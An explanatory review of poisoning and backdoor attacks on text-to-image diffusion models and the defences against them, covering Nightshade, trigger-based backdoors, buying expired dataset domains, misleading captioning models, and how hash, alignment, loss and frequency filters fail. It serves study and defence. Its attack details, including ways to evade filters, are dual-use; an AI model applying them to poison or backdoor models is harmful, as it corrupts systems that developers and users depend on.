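# Poisoned training data in text-to-image models: how it is detected, how it is removed, and where the defences fail

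## How does a text-to-image model learn, and what is poisoned data?

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns from pairs of images and captions, often hundreds of millions, which developers gather from the web, shared datasets and files that other users publish. Data poisoning means adding or altering some of those pairs so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. A defender can filter the data before training, or afterwards audit the model, screen prompts or change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Each of these defences depends on some detail of how the models learn.

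### From noise to a picture

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which learn to draw by learning to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 noise levels. At level 1 a picture looks untouched, and at level 1,000 almost nothing of it remains. To train the network, they took a clean image $x_0$, picked a level $t$ at random and mixed in noise:

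$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, a random draw from a normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The network receives the noisy image and the level, and it has to guess the noise. The loss, which training pushes down, is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, levels and noise draws:

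$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

To make a new image, the trained network starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise it predicts, and repeats until a picture is left.

Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore trained an encoder that compresses each image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$, and a decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. Diffusion then runs on the latent. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in much of the poisoning research, works this way. Attackers can exploit the compression by altering an image so that it looks unchanged to a person but is encoded as a different latent.

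The caption comes in through a text encoder, which turns it into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Stable Diffusion takes its encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that other researchers had trained to match images with captions. With $y$ for the caption and $\tau(y)$ for its vectors, the loss becomes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

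This formula does not check whether the caption matches the image. If the caption reads "dog" and the image shows a cat, the network lowers its error by treating "dog" as a clue that there is a cat under the noise.

The words reach the image through cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues added to the denoising network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

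The network computes $Q$ from the latent, with one row for each image region, and $K$ and $V$ from the text, with one row for each token. The product $QK^{\top}$ gives a score for each pair of region and token, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ (where $d$ is the length of the vectors) keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each region's scores into weights that add up to one, and the region receives the sum of the rows of $V$ multiplied by those weights. The weights for a single word form a map of where that word affects the picture. *A-STAR* (2023) shows such maps for a cat and a bird, and each map highlights the matching animal.

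Several defences use these cross-attention maps, but some newer models no longer have separate cross-attention layers. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide recent models into those that keep these layers and those that join text and image tokens into one sequence. In their own comparison of otherwise similar baselines, the strongest joined design scored 86.82 on a prompt-following benchmark, against 84.66 for cross-attention, and was far better at rendering long text. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that attention in two joined models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, concentrates at the border between text and image tokens, at certain text positions and at image corners. In FLUX.1, one fixed text position drew the most attention in about 13% of the units they measured. A defence that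 reads cross-attention maps in Stable Diffusion needs to be tested again on joined models before anyone relies on it there.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's hold on the picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the conditioning information (for a text-to-image model, the caption) at random during training, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. At drawing time the network makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

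$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

Here $c$ is the encoded prompt. A larger $w$ gives cleaner but less varied pictures. It also exaggerates the associations the model has learned for the prompt's words, including any planted ones.

Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on further pairs. Developers do it because training from scratch is expensive. The first version of Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 hours of GPU time, or 600,000 dollars, according to *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023). A cheaper variant is LoRA, introduced for language models in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns only a small correction, so that $W' = W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with few entries. A typical LoRA file for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 25 MB, against roughly 5 GB for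 the whole model, according to *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025). People trade these files by the tens of thousands on sites like Civitai and Hugging Face, where the uploader's tags are often the only guide to what a file contains.

### A corrupted word, a backdoor and a protected painting

The simplest kind of poisoning changes what a model draws for an ordinary word. In an example from Shan and colleagues, the attacker puts enough pictures of cats under captions about dogs that the model draws a cat for any user who asks for a dog, as in "a large dog driving a car". These pairs are called dirty-label poison, because anyone who compares the image with the caption can see that they don't match. Clean-label poison looks correctly captioned to a person but still corrupts what the model learns. Nightshade, the attack that Shan and colleagues built, does this by hiding its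 changes in the pixels. An attacker can target any concept, meaning anything a prompt can name and a model can draw, such as an object, a person or a style.

A backdoor changes a model's output only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so someone testing the model with normal prompts will not notice it. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) altered Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that a Cyrillic "o", which looks just like the Latin letter, acts as the trigger. The model draws boats on a lake when prompted for them, but if the same prompt contains the Cyrillic letter, it draws the singer Rick Astley. Attackers can also plant backdoors through training pairs by putting the trigger in the captions.

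Triggers vary widely in their effects. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that covers nine attacks and four defences, distinguishes backdoors that produce one fixed image, stamp a patch on the picture, add an object, swap one object for another, or change the style. A detector that performs well on fixed images may do badly on a subtle change of style, because the rest of the picture still follows the prompt.

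Protective perturbations use techniques similar to poisoning to stop people from imitating an artist's style. The artist runs their pictures through a tool such as Glaze or Mist, which changes the pixels slightly, and then posts them. If somebody fine-tunes a private copy of a model on 10 or 20 of those pictures, it imitates the style badly. Poisoning can also be protective, and Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade for owners whose work gets scraped against their wishes. But Nightshade is meant to change the base model for everybody who uses it, while Glaze and Mist affect one person's fine-tuned copy and are designed for cases where most of its training images are protected. A trainer who filters for hidden pixel changes may well remove both protected and poisoned images.

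### What the attacker can touch, and what the defender holds

The weakest attacker can only supply training data. Shan and colleagues assume an attacker who can get a small number of image-caption pairs into the dataset and practise on an open model, but has no access to the training process. An ordinary internet user could do this by posting images and waiting for a scraper to collect them. The defender has the entire dataset, full control of training, and the chance to delete anything before it does harm. But poisoned pairs are hard to find in such large datasets. LAION-Aesthetic, a popular training set, has 600 million pairs, and the defender doesn't know which concept the attacker picked, or whether there is an attacker at all.

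An attacker who supplies a fine-tuning set needs fewer poisoned pairs, because there are fewer clean pairs to dilute them. But some defences are also easier. The set is often small enough to inspect by eye, and if the base model came from a trustworthy source, the defender can run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and see what changed.

Defence is harder when the attacker controls the weights of a published model. Struppek and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a clean text encoder, alters it and republishes it, perhaps at a web address that resembles the real one. The researchers planted one backdoor in under two minutes. This attacker also controls the loss, and so can train the encoder directly for stealth. The researchers used a loss with one term that pulled the encoder's output on prompts containing the trigger towards the attacker's target, and another that kept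 its output on clean prompts close to the original encoder's.

Someone who downloads such a model gets the weights but not the training data, so they can't filter the data. The same is true of most honest models. Zeng and colleagues note that many leading developers release their weights but keep their training data private. LoRA files are a partial exception. Yuan and colleagues point out that a LoRA file only works when loaded alongside its base model, so an auditor will usually have the base model for comparison.

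### Measuring attacks and defences

| Measure | Definition | What a defender wants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of test prompts for which the model produces what the attacker wanted | Low |
| Recall | Share of poisoned examples that a detector flags | High |
| False positive rate | Share of clean examples that a detector flags by mistake | Low |
| Precision | Share of flagged examples that really are poisoned | High |
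| AUROC | Chance that a detector scores a random poisoned example above a random clean one | Near 1 (guessing gives 0.5) |
| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of generated images and real ones | Low |
| CLIP score | Similarity between CLIP's vector for an image and its vector for a text | High for the honest prompt, low for the attacker's target |

The detection measures can make a detector look better than it is when poison is rare, as it usually is. Suppose 100 pairs out of 100,000 are poisoned, and a filter has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 poisoned pairs but also flags 999 clean ones, so its precision is about 8%. Whether that's acceptable depends on how the filter is used. A trainer loses very little by discarding a thousand good images, but a service that blocked 1% of its customers' innocent prompts would get complaints. AUROC has a related weakness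 because it averages over every threshold, including those with intolerably high false positive rates. A high AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee good recall when the false positive rate must be low.

Attack success rate depends on how the generated images are judged. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) describes a separate classifier for each type of backdoor, while Lin and colleagues used an image classifier for some targets and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can read images, for most. Rates from papers that use different methods are therefore not strictly comparable. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could describe a poisoned image model, because an image can partly match what the attacker wanted, so they used measures that compare the text encoder's outputs.

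Researchers use FID to check for damage to a model's normal output. They generate thousands of images from ordinary captions, pass them and a set of real photographs through an image-recognition network, and compare the averages and spreads of the resulting features. FID is poor at revealing backdoors. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) reports fine-tuning experiments on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny images, without text prompts. For one target image, the backdoor mostly failed when 5% of the training data was poisoned but reproduced its target almost perfectly at 20% (similarity rose from 0.31 to 1.00), while FID on clean samples rose from 8.53 to 8.89. With a different target, FID rose more, from 9.92 to 12.86, but a user with no clean version to compare could hardly interpret either score.

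CLIP scores with the same name can be calculated differently. A target CLIP score compares the image from a triggered prompt with the attacker's intended description. In the 2023 multimodal poisoning experiments, the "benign" score compared that same image with the original prompt, so a low value points to a working backdoor. Lin and colleagues use their benign score to measure the model's behaviour on clean inputs, so a low value points to a damaged model.

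### Attackers who know the defence

Any detector depends on poison leaving some trace, such as a mismatched caption or an unusual attention map. Researchers often test new detectors on published attacks, whose designers had no reason to hide that particular trace. High recall in such a test shows that these attacks leave the trace, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker has to leave it.

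An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. This may take little extra work for an attacker who controls the weights. Struppek and colleagues balanced two goals in one loss, and somebody with the same access could add the detector's signal as a third. Data-only attackers have fewer options, since they can't change the loss and must release their images before they know which filter a trainer will run. But trainers tend to reuse published filters, so an attacker can make a decent guess.

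To evade a defence, an attacker may have to use more poisoned pairs or a clumsier trigger, or accept a weaker effect. An adaptive test therefore needs to report attack success as well as recall. If recall drops from 95% to 20% and the attack works as well as before, the defence has failed. But if the evasive attack succeeds only one time in ten, the defence has helped considerably despite the low recall. Tests against fixed attacks are still worth running first, because they take little effort and a defence that fails them can be rejected, though passing them is weaker evidence that a defence works. Attacks and defences have been studied for longer in image classifiers, where adaptive attacks have often bypassed defences against poisoning, as Shan and colleagues note.

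## How much poisoned data is enough, and how does it get in?

Older poisoning attacks typically needed close to 20% of the training set, according to Shan and colleagues. For LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million image-caption pairs, that would mean planting about 120 million pictures, which no ordinary attacker could do. But an attacker who wants to change what a model draws for "dog" only has to outweigh the pairs that teach it about dogs, which are far fewer.

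### Why a huge dataset offers little protection

Shan and colleagues counted how often each concept occurs in LAION-Aesthetic. More than 92% of the concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the image-text pairs, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. They call this concept sparsity.

Poisoned pairs' share of a concept's examples matters more than their share of the whole dataset. The loss is an average over all pairs, but a pair captioned "a red bus in the rain" does very little to change what the word "dog" contributes to a picture. If a hypothetical concept has 5,000 clean pairs and an attacker adds 500 poisoned ones, the attacker supplies about 9% of the examples that name the concept, even though those 500 make up less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Adding another 100 million pictures of other things would barely dilute the poison.

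So there is no single answer to how much poison is enough. Rare concepts are cheap to attack and common ones cost more.

### From 1,000 poisoned pairs to 100

Shan and colleagues started with plain dirty-label poison. When they trained a small diffusion model from scratch with 500 mislabelled image-caption pairs for one concept, the attack succeeded 77–82% of the time. SDXL, a much larger version of Stable Diffusion, took 750 to 1,000 such pairs.

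Nightshade reduced the number of poisoned pictures needed for SDXL to about 100. Its pictures are clean-label poison, so a dog still looks like a dog, but its latent resembles a cat's. The attack needs fewer pictures partly because the latents of all its pictures for a concept are made to resemble those of similar, typical images of the wrong thing, which gives them a consistent effect on training. Ordinary mislabelled photographs of cats vary a good deal in pose and setting, so their effects partly cancel out.

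These results date from 2023–24. Shan and colleagues got the figure of 100 by continuing to train the released SDXL model on a much smaller set of pairs, not by training it from scratch. The 100 poisoned pictures were therefore diluted far less than they would be among 600 million.

The damage also spreads to other concepts. Poison aimed at "fantasy art" spoiled pictures of dragons too, because the model had learned the two ideas together. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), by a different group, reports a similar effect. The researchers poisoned models so that harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat" produced hateful memes, and prompts they had not targeted began to produce meme-like pictures as well. This happened even between concepts that people would consider dissimilar, such as trucks and airplanes. The researchers traced the spread to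 similarity between the pictures that the clean model generates for each prompt. A trainer who suspects that one word is poisoned should therefore test related words too, but can't rely on intuition to identify them.

Shan and colleagues also made Nightshade poison with one model and trained a different model on it. The poison was less effective than on the original model, but still succeeded most of the time. This matters because an attacker rarely knows which model will be trained on the scraped images.

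### When many concepts are poisoned at once

Shan and colleagues found that poisoning 250 concepts at once left the model unable to draw sensible pictures even for ordinary prompts. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-text pairs and poisoned between 100 and 500 common nouns, with only 40 poisoned pairs for each. They then prompted the model for a seashell and a balloon, which were neither poisoned nor close in meaning to any poisoned concept. As the number of poisoned concepts rose, the pictures became incoherent and the cross-attention maps for the two words turned into scattered noise. The same happened when they trained a model from scratch with 500 poisoned concepts.

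Their explanation treats words and images as two maps. Words with similar meanings lie close together on the first, and images with similar features lie close together on the second. Training has to line the two maps up, which is easiest when neighbours on one correspond to neighbours on the other:

$$D_{\text{img}}(x_1,x_2) \propto D_{\text{txt}}(y_1,y_2)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the encoded images, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the encoded texts paired with them, and each $D$ is a distance on one of the maps. If an attacker pairs "bird" with pictures of chandeliers while "sparrow" is still paired with pictures of sparrows, two words that are close together now have pictures that are far apart. A model can learn one such exception, but with hundreds of them it learns something like an average of the conflicting pairings, and an average of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle has no recognisable subject.

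Ding and colleagues define a score for this strain, which they call alignment difficulty, and prove that it rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a high score makes a model collapse, and support this with experiments. They also found that clean-label poison causes the same collapse but has to affect more concepts to do equal damage.

The collapse is less alarming than it sounds because it involved a lot of poisoned data. Forty pairs for each of 500 concepts comes to 20,000 pairs, or 40% of the fine-tuning set. A trainer would also notice that the model had stopped drawing seashells, and could go back to an earlier copy. The collapse might satisfy an attacker who only wants to damage the model, but not one planting backdoors, who needs a working model to carry them. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats the collapse as an established obstacle and looks for ways to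 plant many backdoors without triggering it.

### Do the results hold on newer models?

The best test on newer models comes from Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They fine-tuned three models, and plain dirty-label pairs succeeded 85% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 93% on SDXL and 100% on FLUX. FLUX doesn't have the separate cross-attention layers of older models, so the weakness evidently doesn't depend on them.

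However, their measure can overstate the attack's success, because it counts any image in which a classifier fails to recognise the prompt's concept, whether or not the image shows what the attacker wanted. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 already fails about 9% of the time on this measure. That is small compared with the attack's success rate of 85% or more, and Wu and colleagues report that the wrong images often did match the attacker's target.

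The amount of poison is a bigger reason for caution. The table shows what share of the training set was poisoned in each of the later experiments, calculated from the researchers' reported counts.

| Experiment | Model and training | Concepts poisoned | Poisoned pairs per concept | Share of training set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | 1 | 200 | 1% | A prompt for a bird gives a chandelier |
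| Ding and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned | 100–500 | 40 | 8–40% | Unpoisoned concepts increasingly break down |
| Wu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, fine-tuned | 25 | 125 | 25% | 85–100% success |
| Wu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | 25 | 500 | 2.5% | 97% success |

A fine-tuning set that is a quarter poison is much closer to an attacker supplying the whole set than to someone posting pictures online and hoping they end up in training data. The training run from scratch is more informative, because each concept's poison made up only 0.1% of the data. But that run used about 500,000 pairs, and LAION-Aesthetic contains roughly 1,200 times as many.

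None of these experiments trained a model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs, so it remains unclear whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs or a fixed proportion of a concept's pairs. If the requirement is a proportion, such as one poisoned pair for every ten clean ones, a word with 240,000 clean pairs would need 24,000 poisoned ones. The Nightshade, implosion and mislabelling experiments also come from the same group at the University of Chicago. The CISPA work independently supports the finding that poisoning spreads between concepts, but it doesn't test the figure of 100.

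The group's papers also differ somewhat on transfer. Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison made for one model is likely to have little effect on others, because the attacker has to know how the victim's encoder represents images. Shan and colleagues had measured substantial transfer, but among models from 2023 or earlier. Neither finding reliably predicts how well clean-label poison would work against a model like FLUX.

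### Machine-written captions close one route and open another

Dirty-label poison relies on false captions, but many developers now replace a picture's original caption with one written by a vision-language model, which can describe images. This practical problem did not arise in the 2023 experiments. Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 well-known text-to-image models. Three came with no information about their training data or captions. Among the other ten, every model from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used machine-written captions.

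If an attacker posts a photograph of a statue labelled "cat", the captioning model removes the poison by replacing the label with a description of a statue. Recaptioning doesn't remove the poison from a Nightshade picture, because the captioning model describes what a person would see, while the poison affects how a different encoder represents the image.

Wu and colleagues showed that an attacker can also target the captioning model. They slightly changed the pixels of a statue photograph so that the model described a cat. The developer's own software then produces the mismatched image and caption, without the attacker editing any captions. Across three open captioning models, the attack worked for 71–73% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89–93% from a second collection of mostly detailed photographs. It also succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services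 from Google and Microsoft, even though the researchers could not see how those services worked internally.

The resulting pairs were generally more effective than ordinary mislabelled ones. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, they succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary pairs, and as few as 25 poisoned images were enough to raise the success rate above 60%. On FLUX, they had no advantage because ordinary mislabelling already worked every time.

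Recaptioning is still worth doing. It removes the crudest attack with no extra work for a developer who wanted better captions anyway, and it forces attackers to change pixels, which defenders can try to detect. But it can't serve as a check on the data when the attack targets the captioning model itself.

### Buying a place in the dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a more reliable way to poison a dataset than posting pictures and waiting for a scraper to collect them. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, publishers of large image datasets usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions without the pictures. Everyone who uses the list has to download the pictures, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anybody can buy them and put different pictures at the listed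 addresses.

In 2022, about 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million image-caption pairs, were on expired domains. Carlini and colleagues calculated that 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the dataset, or around 40,000 images. They also checked the newer COYO-700M dataset on the day it was released in August 2022. They found that 1,000 dollars would already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting the links.

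To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only an error message. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier poisoning by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The only match was a domain reseller showing advertisements.

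The attacker can't edit the captions in the list but can use them to choose domains. Someone who wants to corrupt "lighthouse" looks for expired domains whose pictures have "lighthouse" in the caption. Each purchase then replaces clean examples of the concept with poisoned ones, and concept sparsity increases the effect of both the loss and the addition. The choice is limited to the domains for sale, though, and those 40,000 cheap images would be scattered over thousands of subjects. A developer who recaptions the images also removes the advantage of choosing domains by their old captions.

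Carlini and colleagues also tested the effect on a model, but they used CLIP, which does not generate images. They replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The attack made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category 60% of the time. In a second test, it got a chosen image flagged as unsafe more than 90% of the time. This is good evidence that poisoning a tiny share of a web-scale dataset can do damage in a full training run. The experiments on image generators don't provide such evidence. But misleading CLIP about one image is a much narrower goal than changing what a generator draws whenever someone types "dog", so we can't use this result to estimate how many poisoned images an attack on a generator would need.

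A related attack exploits datasets built from regular snapshots of Wikipedia. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make a malicious edit shortly before the visit, and the snapshot keeps it even if an editor reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this attack could have reached 6.5% of English articles. They proposed visiting articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot until it could include moderators' corrections. The attack mainly threatens language models, though some image datasets also list pictures from Wikipedia.

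According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), most published attacks on text-to-image models enter through fine-tuning data or earlier training data. The paper itself examines attacks through preference data, which developers use later to adjust a trained model to people's tastes.

### Checking that a picture has not changed

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting against expired domains with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the code completely. The publisher computes a hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ and lists it with the image's address and caption. The download program then computes the hash of the file it finds at that address, $H(x_i')$, and discards the file if the two hashes differ. An attacker who later buys the domain cannot make a different image with the same hash, even if they know how the defence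 works.

However, checking hashes also rejects many good pictures, because websites often resize, crop and recompress their images, and each change alters the hash. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore have rejected 62% of the live images. Nearly all of these were presumably harmless, since the search for attacks in this dataset turned up only the advertisements. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture is resized, would avoid most of these rejections. But attackers can design images to fool them, so Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on them here.

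By the time Carlini and colleagues last revised their paper, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets had added the strict hashes after the researchers contacted them. These datasets included LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B and both Conceptual Captions datasets. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the downloads they observed. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already had them, but for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify them.

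Hashes would also miss some poisoned images even if more datasets used them. A matching hash shows only that an image hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash, which may be well after the image was first collected. Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M files, so that dataset's hashes presumably come from a later download and would match any images that had been altered by then. An image that was poisoned before it was first indexed will also pass the check, whether it was posted by an artist using Nightshade on their own website or by an attacker on theirs.

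## Can poisoned image–caption pairs be filtered out one by one?

Checking hashes can't reveal that an image was poisoned before it was indexed, so whoever trains the model also has to examine the image–caption pairs themselves. The simplest filters score each pair separately and discard those with the worst scores. Others count how often each concept occurs. All of these filters work only if the poisoned pairs are unusual by some measure that the attacker hasn't controlled.

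### Does the caption fit the picture?

An alignment filter measures how well each caption matches its picture. It runs the picture through CLIP's image encoder $f$ and the caption through CLIP's text encoder $g$, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

According to Wu and colleagues, trainers typically drop pairs that score below 0.2 anyway, because such captions are too poor to learn from. Dirty-label poison should also score low, since a photograph of a cat and the word "dog" produce vectors that point in different directions.

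Shan and colleagues found that alignment filtering caught 89% of dirty-label poison but only 47% of Nightshade poison, at a false positive rate of 10%. Nightshade's hidden changes target the image generator's encoder, not CLIP's. Random guessing would have caught only 10% of the poison, so the changes presumably still lower CLIP's score for some of the pictures.

A loss filter scores each image–caption pair by its training loss. The trainer runs the pair through a model they believe to be clean and averages the loss over several noise levels and random draws of noise, because some are much harder to predict than others. Poison should have a high loss because it contradicts what the clean model has learned, but so do many harmless pictures, such as those that show a rare animal or were taken from an odd angle. In Shan and colleagues' test, a loss filter missed more than half of the Nightshade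 poison while wrongly flagging 10% of the clean pairs.

Losing those clean pairs may hurt the model more than losing the same number of clean pairs chosen at random. Wu and colleagues argue that the clean pairs a loss filter removes are likely to be new material, which trainers most want the model to learn from.

Shan and colleagues also built the attack they were testing, so they had little reason to tune the filters as thoroughly as a developer defending a model would. But they didn't adapt Nightshade to evade each filter, and an attacker who did might evade them better.

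### What a recall of 47% means in practice

Suppose a trainer has 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poisoned ones, and runs a filter with 47% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The filter removes 141 poisoned pairs and 10,000 clean ones. Only about 1.4% of the pairs it removes are poisoned, and 159 poisoned pairs stay in the training set.

The Nightshade paper gives much higher precision figures at the same recall and false positive rate. The two results are compatible, because precision depends on how much of the test set is poison. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then:

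$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}$$

The same filter, with $R = 0.47$ and $F = 0.10$, gives very different precision on different mixes:

| Poisoned share of the data | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 0.3% (300 among 100,000 clean pairs) | 1.4% |

At these rates, precision exceeds 50% only if more than about 18% of the data is poison. Researchers have a good reason to build test sets with that much poison, since they need many poisoned samples to measure recall, but a trainer shouldn't expect the same precision on scraped data. Even the 89% recall against dirty-label poison would give a precision of only 2.6% in the example. On LAION-Aesthetic's 600 million pairs, a 10% false positive rate means discarding about 60 million good ones.

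The filter's low precision would be tolerable if it stopped the attack, but the 159 surviving pairs are more than the 100 or so Nightshade pictures that corrupted a concept in SDXL. A filter with recall $R$ misses a fraction $1-R$ of the poison, so an attacker who needs $N$ pictures to survive must plant $N/(1-R)$. For 100 Nightshade pictures to survive, the attacker must plant about 190. For dirty-label poison, which needed at least 750 pairs on SDXL, the attacker would have to plant about 6,800.

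So with alignment filtering, an attacker needs about nine times as many poisoned pictures for the crude attack, but less than twice as many for Nightshade. This assumes that the pictures that get through are as effective as the ones the filter catches. They may be less effective if the pictures with the strongest hidden changes are also the easiest to spot.

### Counting concepts and comparing gradients

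In frequency analysis, the trainer counts how many captions mention each concept and investigates any concept whose count has risen suspiciously above its usual level. This can reveal an attack because adding pictures labelled "dog" always raises the count for "dog".

The rise may be too small to notice, though. If a concept normally has 5,000 pairs, 100 poisoned ones raise the count by 2%. In random samples, a count that size varies by about $\sqrt{5000}\approx 71$ by chance, so roughly 8% of harmless concepts would show a rise of 100 or more. In a dataset with 10,000 such concepts, the trainer would have about 800 false alarms to investigate. Real datasets vary more than random samples, because the news and the place of collection affect what people post, as Shan and colleagues note.

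Counting should work better for rare concepts, since 100 extra pairs would triple the count of a concept that had only 50. But an attacker who buys expired domains replaces the pictures and leaves the captions alone, so the count doesn't change. Even a correct alarm identifies only the concept, so the trainer still has to separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones or drop the concept.

A gradient filter measures how each pair would change the model. The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that a pair calls for in every weight. The trainer computes it for each pair separately and flags pairs whose gradient is unusually large or points in an unusual direction. If $\ell$ is the pair's loss for a single noise draw, the gradient is

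$$\nabla_\theta \ell=-2J^{\top}(\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of it, and $J$ records how that prediction responds to each weight. A larger prediction error therefore tends to give a larger gradient, so the size of the gradient repeats much of what the loss already showed, including the false alarms. The direction carries more information but is expensive to use, because a gradient has one entry for every weight in the model.

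Poisoned examples may not stand out by the direction of their gradients either. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relates the effect of a poison set to how often its pattern occurs and whether its examples' gradients reinforce one another. Each gradient could be unremarkable while together they push the model towards the attacker's target. Nightshade's pictures for a concept resemble one another in latent space, so their gradients may well cluster, and a filter that looks for isolated outliers would then miss them.

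### An independent test of alignment filtering

Li and Xiao's group has no connection with the Chicago researchers behind Nightshade. They used CLIP alignment as a baseline for their own method, which compares examples across a whole dataset. Their 19 attack set-ups target CLIP, models that describe pictures or answer questions about them, and image encoders. None targets an image generator, so the recall figures don't apply directly to text-to-image models, but they do measure how often poison in general can be detected by a mismatch between picture and text.

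On average, the alignment filter caught 36.5% of the poison and removed 4.6% of the clean pairs. But it caught more than 93% of the poison in six set-ups and less than 27% in the other 13, so the average describes none of the attacks well. In ten of those 13, it caught under 10%, not much better than discarding pairs at random.

All the poison from two of the attacks, Shadowcast and MP-Nav, passed the filter. Shadowcast pairs its pictures with plausible text, so there is no obvious mismatch for an alignment score to detect. VDC, a more elaborate filter that uses vision-language models to look for inconsistencies between picture and text, caught 14% of Shadowcast's poison and none of MP-Nav's. On average across all 19 set-ups, VDC caught 46.9% of the poison but also discarded 23% of the clean pairs.

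The individual recall figures may be unreliable. For an attack called BadCLIP, Li and colleagues report 97.7% recall for alignment filtering in their main comparison, but at most 13% in a separate experiment with a similar false positive rate. The wide split between attacks is better supported than any one figure, because recall is either very high or very low for so many attacks. High recall against one attack is therefore weak evidence that a filter will catch another.

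### When the captioning model is the target

A trainer can replace every caption with a machine-written one instead of discarding badly captioned pairs. Shan and colleagues tried this against Nightshade, and the attack became only slightly less effective.

Recaptioning also fails against pictures altered to mislead the captioning model, so Wu and colleagues tested whether filters could catch the resulting falsely captioned pairs. They used the open captioning model CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and chose the four pairs of concepts for which the mislabelling worked best. They set each filter to discard 5% of the clean image–caption pairs.

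| Filter | What it scores | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image quality | How attractive the picture is, according to a CLIP-based model | 6% |
| Caption quality | How closely the wording resembles known good captions | 1% |
| Training loss | How badly a diffusion model predicts the noise | 45% |
| Alignment | How well the caption fits the picture, according to CLIP | 100% |

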